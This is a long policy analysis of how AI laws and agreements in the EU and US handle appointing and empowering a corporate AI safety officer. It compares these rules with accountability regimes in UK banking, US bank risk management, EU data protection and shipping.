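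The last indicator is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace. Like the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois, this indicator protects disclosures but not a refusal to approve a release.

The table compares the code with the six powers of a safety officer.

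| Power | What the code provides | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Measure 8.2 lists it among the resources | Required of signatories |
| A route to the board | A board committee oversees risk, and an audit chief or similar provides assurance to the board | Part of the presumed arrangement; no express route for the monitoring executive |
| Stop authority | Measure 4.2 obliges the company not to proceed when risks are unacceptable | Binds the company, but gives the executive no power |
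| Staff, budget and compute | Measure 8.2 lists all three | Required, in "appropriate" amounts |
| Independence from product targets | Measure 8.1 separates the executive from research and product work; Measure 8.3 mentions incentives | The separation earns a presumption; the incentives are an example |
| Protection from removal | Measure 8.3 mentions retaliation against people who inform the authorities | An example, and limited to disclosures |

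EU privacy law gives data protection officers stronger protection by forbidding companies to dismiss them for doing their job. The drafters therefore had a precedent for protecting safety executives in the same way.

### What legal force does the code have?

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting call the safety chapter "a way of complying" with the duties on systemic risk, which allows for other ways to comply.

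Signing helps a company because the European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on the chapter to meet their duties. The Commission also keeps a public list of signatories. However, the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, has the same legal duties as one that has. It can show compliance through other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Commitment 8 of the Code is based on Article 55 of the Act, which requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not mention a safety officer. Meta could therefore argue that its assessments are sound even if nobody outside its product organisation monitors them.

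Meta's argument may not succeed. CSET suggests that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate what will be expected of AI developers around the world. If the Commission treats it that way, Meta will face much the same questions as a signatory about who owns a risk, who checks the owner, and what resources they have, but it will have no presumption to rely on.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. The power to demand information matters most for the safety officer, because the Commission could use the minutes of a launch meeting and related emails to see whether anyone had listened to her.

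However, the Commission enforces the Act, and the Act does not require such an officer. An officer with little authority would probably matter as evidence that the company had failed to assess or mitigate a risk properly. The Commission seems unlikely to recall a model merely because the company's chief risk officer reported to the wrong person.

### The draft Great American AI Act

The federal proposal closest to the Illinois Act comes from US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

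The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have an auditor assess a large developer's internal controls, including "the designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance". California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same wording. Illinois had replaced that wording with "such implementation" two weeks before the date on the federal draft.

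Like the Illinois Act, the draft does not require the developer to designate anyone, although its part on frameworks calls for "internal governance practices".

The audit would be much tougher than the one in Illinois. It would take place twice a year, and only organisations licensed by a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could carry it out. Auditors would have access to unredacted records and staff, and would have to report any material limits on that access. They would also judge whether the company's governance was good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

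The auditor would also recommend corrective actions. If she found that Alder's officer could not read test transcripts without the product team's help, she might recommend direct access. Within 30 days of the audit, Alder would have to tell the Center what it has done or intends to do about her recommendations, and include her signed opinion on whether that is enough. Alder could still refuse to follow them, but it would have to tell the Center, which can order further audits.

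The fines could also be larger. A developer that broke its own framework would face up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. If Birch's head of product released a model during a hold and left it on the market for 30 days, the maximum fine might reach $30 million, assuming a court treated the violation as continuing. Under the Illinois Act, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

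But these rules might not last long. Developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the section on frameworks would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, which suggests it could displace some state rules. A federal audit requirement with an expiry date might then replace the one in Illinois.

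*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many observers thought the GAAIA draft was unlikely to get through committee or the House because parts of the industry and various members of Congress opposed it.

Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a client alert from October, mentions the bill's provisions on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, but does not mention a duty to appoint a responsible officer.

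### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems;
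- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

The accord uses the same two verbs as Illinois, but applies them to different people. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will "empower an internal team" and "designate an independent committee of the board of directors". The accord puts no individual between the team and the committee, so a company could keep the promise without having a senior executive who answers for safety.

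The board committee still helps safety staff. The teams that operate the controls and the internal auditors report to it, so their findings should reach directors without depending on the chief executive's goodwill. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. But the four layers give the safety team no right to halt a release, and include no rules on its budget, pay or protection from dismissal. They also don't require the company to fix a problem before it releases the model.

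The internal team's job is also ambiguous. It tests whether controls work, which resembles internal audit, and makes sure that problems get fixed, which is closer to management. The same people could therefore end up reviewing their own fixes.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord's text suggests only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves. State law could give the accord some indirect force, because a company that falsely told the public it had empowered such a team might break the California and Illinois rules against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

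Officials met the companies again on December 3 and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists, citing a White House statement. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

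The September text included a promise to "empower" a team, but the December milestone is to "form" one. A company can meet that milestone by naming the team's members on December 31, regardless of what they are allowed to do. The auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist, so they would have little to audit against at first.

Meta signed the accord but has not signed the EU code. If it sets up a working board committee and hires a competent auditor to satisfy the US government, it could use both to persuade the Commission that it manages systemic risk properly without the code.

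## Why require a named person as well as a responsible company?

Lawmakers have said little about why a law should also require a company to put someone in charge of safety, when the company itself can pay a fine, publish a framework and recall a model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of California's SB 1047, mentions designating senior personnel alongside audits, as a way to make sure a developer follows its safety protocol, but gives no separate argument for it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that developers "must take basic precautions against serious risks", which is a reason to regulate companies but not specifically to require a named person. In Illinois, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mostly explained why a state was acting before Congress, judging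 by the remarks that the law firm Akerman quotes.

There are four reasons to require a named officer, drawn mainly from philosophy and research on AI governance. Many people contribute to a release, but no one person is accountable for it. Warnings get lost on their way to senior management. Staff who are paid to ship products give too little weight to rare disasters. Finally, a regulator needs someone who can answer its questions.

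### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980; online edition 2014) that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

At the hypothetical company Alder, the tester, the product team, the safety officer and the head of product all had a part in releasing a model with weak safeguards. If the model then helps someone make a pathogen, each of them can blame somebody else.

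Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues that it is not enough to hold only the company or only individuals responsible. If only the company answers for a harm, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each did. If investigators look for culprits afterwards, they may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let an executive "take responsibility" without consequences. Thompson accepts that governments should fine companies, but argues that fines alone are not enough.

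On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This rules out some common excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone involved could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Alder's head of product could not excuse himself by saying he never expected his team to play down a bad result, because he should know that people in a hurry cut corners.

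Even so, the damage from a large disaster can far exceed what any one person's mistakes would account for. Thompson therefore proposes designating overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, "we will know whom to blame", even if many people contributed to the next disaster. The overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, so that they cannot plead compulsion or ignorance. The organisation should also create new posts for them instead of adding the duty to existing jobs, which is a reason against making the head of research the safety officer.

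Thompson's argument supports giving the officer real authority as much as it supports naming one. Alder's product team withheld the transcripts from the safety officer, and she had no right to stop the launch. She could truthfully plead both ignorance and compulsion, so naming her only added another person who was not to blame.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that Thompson and others are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. Braham and van Hees later distinguish a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility at Alder looks fragmented, since the head of product answers for shipping early and his team for the poor summary. The officer's job would then be to consider both failures together before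 the release, which is a more modest but still good reason to have her.

Assigning responsibility early also has a practical benefit, because investigators may be reluctant to blame individuals after something goes wrong. Thompson writes that the commission on the September 11 attacks interviewed hundreds of people and deliberately blamed none of them. One of its chairs later said that naming bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Executives investigating their own company's release would probably face similar pressure not to name anyone.

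### Warnings that get lost

The people who first see a dangerous test result usually work several levels below those who decide on the release. Each manager in between shortens the message, and some have reason to soften it.

Suppose each manager passes on a serious warning intact 80% of the time. A warning that has to go through three managers then reaches the board about 51% of the time. If the tester also alerts a safety officer who is just as reliable and reports directly to the board, the chance rises to about 90%.

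This assumes that the two routes fail independently, which they won't if the officer gets her information from the product team. Schuett warns about risk staff who see only what the business side shows them, and that risk is one reason to have an internal audit chief check the officer's reports.

Whistleblower protection, which California and Illinois both provide, is another way to get warnings out. It helps most when an employee is sure that something is badly wrong, because few people would risk their careers over a test result as inconclusive as Alder's. An officer can deal with such results routinely.

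### Staff who are paid to ship

The California Legislature's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 begins with an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". An individual manager can face the same incentives.

Suppose releasing a model a week early is worth $300,000 to the company and its customers, but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so it would be better to wait. The product manager, however, gets a $50,000 bonus if the model ships this quarter. A disaster would cost her a job worth perhaps $2 million over her career, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is an expected loss of only $2,000. If she considers only her own finances, she will release the model early.

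She can make this mistake without being greedy. Thompson notes that legitimate goals can also put pressure on people, as when the wish for more energy conflicts with safe drilling. A team that sincerely expects its model to speed up medical research may be just as impatient as one that wants profit.

An officer whose pay does not depend on launches has less reason to discount the risk of disaster. But she still works for the company, and the employees also doubted in their letter that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047, wanted independent audits because technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". That is a reason to have outside auditors as well as an officer.

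The officer may also be too cautious. If she gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products, she may hold back models that ought to be released. This is a good reason to let the chief executive override her, provided he does so in writing.

### Someone who can answer questions

A regulator knows much less about a model than the company that built it. Akerman notes that the Illinois Act relies on the expertise of private auditors instead of the state's own, "which may be lacking".

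The difference matters most in an emergency. In Illinois, according to Akerman, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The official who receives the report will want to know which model is involved, whether it is still running and who can switch it off. A safety officer who reads the test results and incident logs could answer these questions over the phone, while the contact the company has registered with the state might have to ask colleagues first.

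This argument is more limited than the others because it supports requiring someone who is well informed and free to speak candidly, but not giving her the power to stop a release.

### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023.

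One of the 50 statements was that these companies should have a chief risk officer, defined as "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management". Of the 38 people who answered, 79% agreed, one disagreed, three were neutral and four didn't know. Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85%. Excluding the four who didn't know, 88% agreed that companies should have a chief risk officer, so the lower score seems to reflect unfamiliarity more than opposition.

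The statement described a designated executive but did not specify the executive's powers. Other statements came closer to granting real authority. For example, 86% of respondents wanted an internal audit team independent of senior management that reported to the board, and 92% agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey did not cover who should order the pause.

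Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents agreed so readily partly because the statements were abstract. They had also chosen experts in AI safety and governance, and suggested that future surveys include people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. At the time, they found no public sign that the companies had chief risk officers, board risk committees or internal audit teams. The survey shows the idea was popular among specialists three years before the Illinois Act, but it did not test whether such officers make companies safer.

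### Are the fines large enough to deter?

The maximum fine for a first violation of the Illinois Act is $1 million. A developer at the Act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about 17.5 hours, and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns it in about ten and a half minutes.

The fine should be compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. Comparing it with daily revenue makes it look trivial, but a company that delays a new model still earns revenue from its old ones.

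Suppose that releasing a model during a safety hold would raise revenue by 5% for one week. A company at the $500 million threshold would gain about $480,000, so the certainty of the maximum fine, $1 million, would deter it. If the chance of that fine were only one in three, the expected fine would be about $333,000, and the company could expect to profit from breaking the hold. The company with $50 billion in revenue would gain about $48 million, so even the certainty of a $1 million fine would make little difference.

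Fines for multiple violations can also add up. A company might break its framework, make a misleading statement about it and fail to report the resulting incident. If a court counted these as one first violation and two later ones, the maximum fine would be $7 million, or about five days' revenue at the threshold. Akerman adds that it is unsettled whether private litigants could use violations of the Act to support other claims, such as those under consumer protection law. Such a lawsuit could cost the company far more than the fine.

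The fines may deter a smaller developer, at least when it expects to get caught, but they are probably too small to deter the largest developers unless those companies commit many violations or face other consequences.

### Does naming an officer add deterrence?

The Illinois Act does not fine the officer personally, so designating one adds no new penalty, but it can make the existing penalty more likely. If the officer objected to a release in writing, the company will find it harder to claim that nobody knew about the danger. In the example above, suppose that her memo raises the chance of the maximum fine from one in three to two in three. The expected fine at the smaller company is then about $667,000, which is more than it would gain by breaking the hold. The company with $50 billion in revenue would still gain more than its expected fine.

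The officer also has her own reputation to protect, and may push harder for safety if the public knows it is her job. But a company that fears a written record of her concerns may ask her to raise them by phone.

California considered making executives personally liable. An early version of SB 1047, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. By August 2024, lawmakers had replaced this with a "statement of compliance", and the official summary of the final bill did not mention perjury. Even the early version would have made only the signatory liable for perjury, who might not have been the safety officer. Because an honest mistake is not perjury, it would also have deterred lying more than carelessness.

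### What could go wrong?

The officer could become a scapegoat. After a disaster, Alder could dismiss her, announce that it had dealt with the problem and keep the head of product who overruled her. Thompson's approach offers some protection, because it makes her responsible for a specific duty, such as reviewing test results and reporting her view, and leaves others responsible for what they decide. A written record of her advice would show whether she had done her job. But this protects her only if she had the information and power to do it, so the objection is a strong one against naming an officer without empowering her.

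The post may also be symbolic. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that were vague about what compliance involved. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signalled compliance whether or not they changed how the employer treated people. She argued that courts came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. An auditor could similarly accept a chief safety officer's title as evidence of compliance, even if the officer had little authority.

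Illinois lawmakers partly guarded against this by telling auditors to assess whether a company has both designated a responsible person and given that person real authority. However, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors verify whether a company complies with its own framework, and cannot meaningfully check vague promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

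Colleagues may also stop worrying about safety once it is someone else's job. An engineer who notices something odd might assume that the safety officer already knows. The usual answer is the three lines model, which leaves the product team responsible for its own risks. Companies can also require two people to approve important decisions. In the 2023 survey, 84% of those who answered the question about this rule supported it. The rule could backfire if each approver relies on the other to check the decision.

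Personal liability might put off good candidates, especially if an officer could face penalties for a disaster she had tried to prevent. The objection does not apply to the Illinois Act, which imposes no such liability. A future law could reduce the problem by penalising only officers who knowingly mislead the regulator or conceal a danger. Cautious people, who may be best suited to the job, might still turn it down.

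The last worry is that paperwork will take time away from safety work. If each member of a ten-person safety team spends one day a week on compliance records, the company loses the equivalent of two full-time testers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that opposed the Illinois bill, warned that the bill's audits could become "process for process's sake". But Akerman estimates that the Act covers perhaps a dozen companies, all of which can afford to hire compliance staff. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 1047, that bill's risk assessments also broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The amount of safety work lost therefore depends mostly on whether the company hires people to keep the records or takes them from the testing team.

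### When do the arguments hold?

The arguments for requiring a named person call for different powers, so an officer can have the powers that one argument calls for and lack those that another does. A well-informed spokesperson with no power to delay anything could answer a regulator's questions, but she would do little to restrain managers who are paid to ship products.

| Argument | It holds if | It fails if |
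|---|---|---|
| Many hands | The officer has a precise duty, and the knowledge and power to carry it out | She can truthfully say that she didn't know or couldn't act |
| Lost warnings | She hears directly from testers and can go straight to the board | All her information comes through the product team |
| Staff paid to ship | Her pay and job don't depend on launches, and her view can change the decision | The head of research holds the post, or the chief executive can remove her for causing a delay |
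| Answering questions | She understands the models and may speak candidly to officials | She only forwards letters to the company's lawyers |
| Added deterrence | Her written objections make a fine more likely, and the fine is large enough to matter | Nobody outside the company sees them, or the gain from a release far exceeds any likely penalty |

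## What have similar rules in other industries achieved?

Banks, shipping companies and organisations that handle a lot of personal data already have to put someone in charge of a particular kind of risk. Five of these requirements resemble the rules for AI companies. They cover senior managers in UK finance, chief risk officers at large US banks, data protection officers in the EU, the "designated person ashore" in shipping, and chief information security officers at financial firms regulated by New York.

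The evidence that similar rules work in other industries is weak. Most of it is based on perceptions, such as managers reporting in surveys that a rule improved behaviour. The best study found that US banks with stronger risk officers took less risk, but this is only a correlation. Neither kind of evidence shows what a legal duty to name an officer achieves by itself. To estimate that effect, a study would have to compare similar companies with and without the duty.

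### How the UK makes senior bankers answerable

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in March 2016 in response to the financial crisis. In 2013, a parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It warned in its report that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", which is close to Thompson's argument about many hands. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, describes how the rules work in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

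A bank must fill certain senior management functions, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee. The PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct, must approve the candidates as fit and proper. Each manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what. The bank must also allocate some prescribed responsibilities, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, so that managers can't later claim that another department was responsible.

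Personal liability comes from the conduct rules. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to control the business she is responsible for, and must take care when she delegates. She isn't liable merely because something went wrong. The regulator judges whether her steps were reasonable given the firm's size and complexity, and can fine her or ban her from the industry if they weren't.

The regime gives managers duties but few of the six powers. It doesn't entitle a chief risk officer to stop a product, read raw data or control a budget. But the threat of a fine gives her a reason to demand these powers, and she may turn down a job without them.

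The regime also covers the people who run the business. If Alder were a British bank, its head of product would probably have a Statement of Responsibilities too, and he would have to show that shipping on Thursday was reasonable. This makes it harder to make the safety officer a scapegoat.

Separate pay rules, which predate the regime, require banks to defer part of their senior managers' bonuses. The bank can cancel the deferred part or reclaim money it has already paid. An AI company could use similar rules to make the people who launch products pay for some of the harm, while keeping its safety officer independent of product targets.

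### What do firms and supervisors think of it?

The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers. Among those that replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 97% of firms had built it into their everyday practices to some degree, beyond what compliance required, citing examples such as better handovers between senior staff. In a separate internal survey, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

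The firms in this survey were answering their own regulator, and a bank gains little by telling its supervisor that its managers behave no better than before. The PRA advises caution for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the 120 or so firms that answered are less than 10% of the 1,500 in the industry. That is a smaller problem, because a result of 95% from a random sample of 120 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

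The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is more persuasive than the PRA's survey because employees have less reason to flatter the regulator, but the set of employees covered grew over those years, and there was no comparison group.

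Pay records are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the bonus of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious events. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent.

*SMCR*, a survey report by the banking trade body UK Finance, found that senior managers understood how they could be held accountable, but some thought the changes had led to too much complexity and a focus on recording decisions. Records are useful to a regulator after an accident, but a manager who fears a fine may spend time writing memos to protect herself instead of looking for faults.

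The regime applied to banks from March 2016 but to most smaller financial firms only from December 2019. Comparing the two groups between those dates might have shown what the regime caused, but the PRA relied on surveys, interviews and regulatory data instead.

### How often do regulators punish senior managers?

Regulators rarely punish senior managers under the regime. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and most of the cases concluded by then involved older rules. The FCA reported opening 37 investigations into individuals under the regime and its insurance counterpart between 2016 and September 2020.

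The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, covers investigations of senior managers that closed between January 2022 and late 2024. Of the 30 with a recorded outcome, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 ended without formal action. Another 23 were still open.

A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* counts three successful actions since 2016 by either regulator against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules. The third was against Mr Hunter of Wyelands Bank, who had at various times done some or all of the work of the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer. When one person holds all three jobs, there is no separate risk or finance chief to challenge the chief executive.

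The PRA's first such case, analysed in Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, involved a role closer to that of an AI safety officer. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer at the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its main technology supplier. Under such a rule, a safety officer who accepted a product team's assurance that a safeguard works without checking it would risk a similar penalty.

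Banks seldom report misconduct by senior managers either. They must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years, when there were about 7,850 senior management functions. That is about one notification a year for every 2,200 functions.

These numbers may be low because managers fear the penalty and behave well, or because the cases are too slow and difficult to deter anyone. Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. FCA investigations that closed in 2023/24 had taken 42 months on average, although five recent ones reached a public outcome in under 16 months. Linklaters expected the Abarca case to be the first of an "imminent series", but few cases have followed.

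The PRA uses the regime more for supervision than for punishment. When its supervisors find a problem at a bank, they increasingly ask in writing which senior manager will fix it. Most of the regime's effect may come from these letters, because a named executive finds them harder to ignore than her company would. The letters only work if the PRA has supervisors who know the bank well enough to find the problem.

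### What is the UK changing?

After ten years, the UK is keeping the core of the regime but cutting its paperwork. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target, shared with both regulators, of halving the burden on firms. It argues that several of the legal requirements do not further improve governance or conduct.

A first round of modest changes took effect in April 2026, and the regulators proposed larger ones on October 22. According to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the proposals would abolish the certification part of the regime, which requires firms to confirm every year that staff below the top level are fit for roles that could cause significant harm. Firms would also notify the regulator of appointments to some senior posts instead of asking for approval.

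Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) lists the posts that would move to notification. They include the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee, but not the chief risk officer. Managers in those posts would keep the same personal duties. Firms would still keep Statements of Responsibilities up to date, but would no longer have to send revised versions to the regulators. The FCA estimates that annual compliance costs of £434.5 million would fall by about 53%.

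The Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval and that the regulators hope to publish final rules by June 30, 2027. Some of the changes need new legislation. The Financial Services and Markets Bill was still before the House of Commons in late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's page on the bill.

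Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that notification could let unsuitable people into senior posts. The approval process screened candidates to some extent. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but some firms may have withdrawn applications because they expected a refusal.

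The government's case for the reforms rests largely on 58 consultation responses, many of them from the firms that bear the costs. The industry's complaints in 2025 deserve as much skepticism as its praise in 2020, which may have depended on who was asking. But even the firms that wanted less paperwork mostly accepted that particular executives should answer for particular risks.

### Do banks with strong risk officers take less risk?

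Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected details by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised their risk management. They combined these into a Risk Management Index, which measures how strong and independent the risk function is. The ingredients include:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer, and whether she is an executive officer;
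- whether she is among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's;
- how often the board's risk committee meets, and whether its independent directors have banking experience.

The pay ratio is a measure of authority that is hard to fake. A bank can call anyone its chief risk officer, but it is less likely to pay that person half as much as the chief executive if it plans to ignore them.

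Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that scored highly in 2006 had lower downside risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Controlling for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance, they also found that banks with higher scores took less risk overall across 2000–2008. In the version published in 2013, which covers 1995–2010, they found that these banks had lower tail risk (less exposure to rare and very large losses) and higher returns on assets. If that holds generally, a strong risk officer doesn't have to make a company less profitable.

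The main difficulty is that cautious banks may choose strong risk officers. The study partly addresses this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting cultural differences between banks. It cannot account for every change within a bank. Suppose a new chief executive who distrusts mortgage securities arrives in 2004, hires a powerful risk officer and orders the traders to sell those securities. The bank's index would rise and its risk would fall, but the officer may have had nothing to do with the lower risk.

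Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using the previous year's index and accounting for the possible influence of past risk on later controls. They conclude that strong controls restrain risk-taking. Their result is good evidence that an officer's standing is correlated with a bank's caution, but weaker evidence that it causes that caution. The index also combines measures of the officer and the board committee, so the benefit could come from experienced directors.

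The study also does not test the effect of a legal duty. Its data end soon after July 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the basis of the US requirement, so the banks with strong officers had chosen to have them. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* notes that some of the largest had done so for years. Fifth Third Bancorp in Cincinnati, for example, set up the forerunner of its risk committee in 2002. A bank that appoints an officer only because the law requires it may well pick a weak one.

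In 2012, Bank Director described a rule requiring banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. She sets risk policies and monitors whether managers keep within their limits. A later version of the rule added that her pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The rule does not give her stop authority. Under EU banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role, a protection that would suit an AI company.

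### What protects a data protection officer?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives its officers more of the six powers on paper than any of the other four regimes. Under Article 37, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must organisations whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. They must publish the officer's contact details and send them to the regulator.

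Article 38 of the GDPR requires an organisation to involve its data protection officer early in every issue that concerns personal data, and to give her the resources she needs and access to the data. She reports directly to the highest level of management. Nobody may instruct her on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She may have other duties if they don't create a conflict of interest.

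In a 2023 case about a German chip maker, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if her other job involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. By the same reasoning, a head of research who decides which models to train could not also check their safety.

The protection covers only dismissal for doing the job, so a company can still remove an officer for other reasons, such as a restructuring, unless national law goes further. German law does, and the court upheld it in 2022.

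Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the data protection officer advises, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator, but has no right to stop a project. The fine for breaking the rules on these officers is up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 billion, compared with $3 million under the Illinois Act.

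The evidence on data protection officers consists mostly of perceptions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, coordinated a 2023 survey that drew more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. Most officers reported that they had the skills they needed and received no instructions about their tasks. But the board found organisations that had not appointed a required officer, officers with too few resources or conflicting jobs, and some with no line to top management. These problems persisted five years after the law took effect, although it expressly forbids all of them. The survey did not test whether organisations with well-protected officers handle data more safely.

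### Why does a ship need someone ashore?

On March 6, 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Captains at the company had asked for a warning light to show whether the doors were shut, but managers on shore had dismissed the idea.

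A public inquiry blamed the company's management as well as the crew. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because English law required them to prove the guilt of a senior individual who could be identified with the company, and no single executive had been clearly responsible for safety.

The disaster helped bring about the International Safety Management Code, which the UN's shipping agency adopted in 1993 and made mandatory in stages from 1998. Section 4 requires each shipping company to designate one or more people ashore with "direct access to the highest level of management". Their responsibility and authority must include monitoring the safety of each ship and ensuring it has adequate resources and support from shore. If managers reject or ignore a captain's request for a warning light, the captain can take it to the designated person, who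 can raise it with the company's most senior management.

Section 5 of the code gives the ship's master, rather than the designated person, overriding authority over decisions about safety and pollution. The master can refuse to sail, and the designated person's role is partly to make sure the company listens to that refusal. An AI company could copy this by letting the head of a testing team hold a release and asking the safety officer to defend the decision before the board.

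It is difficult to tell how much the designated person has achieved, because the same code also introduced written safety procedures, accident reporting, internal audits and certificates, and other shipping rules changed in the same years. If accidents fell after 1998, a simple comparison of the years before and after could not separate the designated person's effect, which may have been large, from the effects of these other changes.

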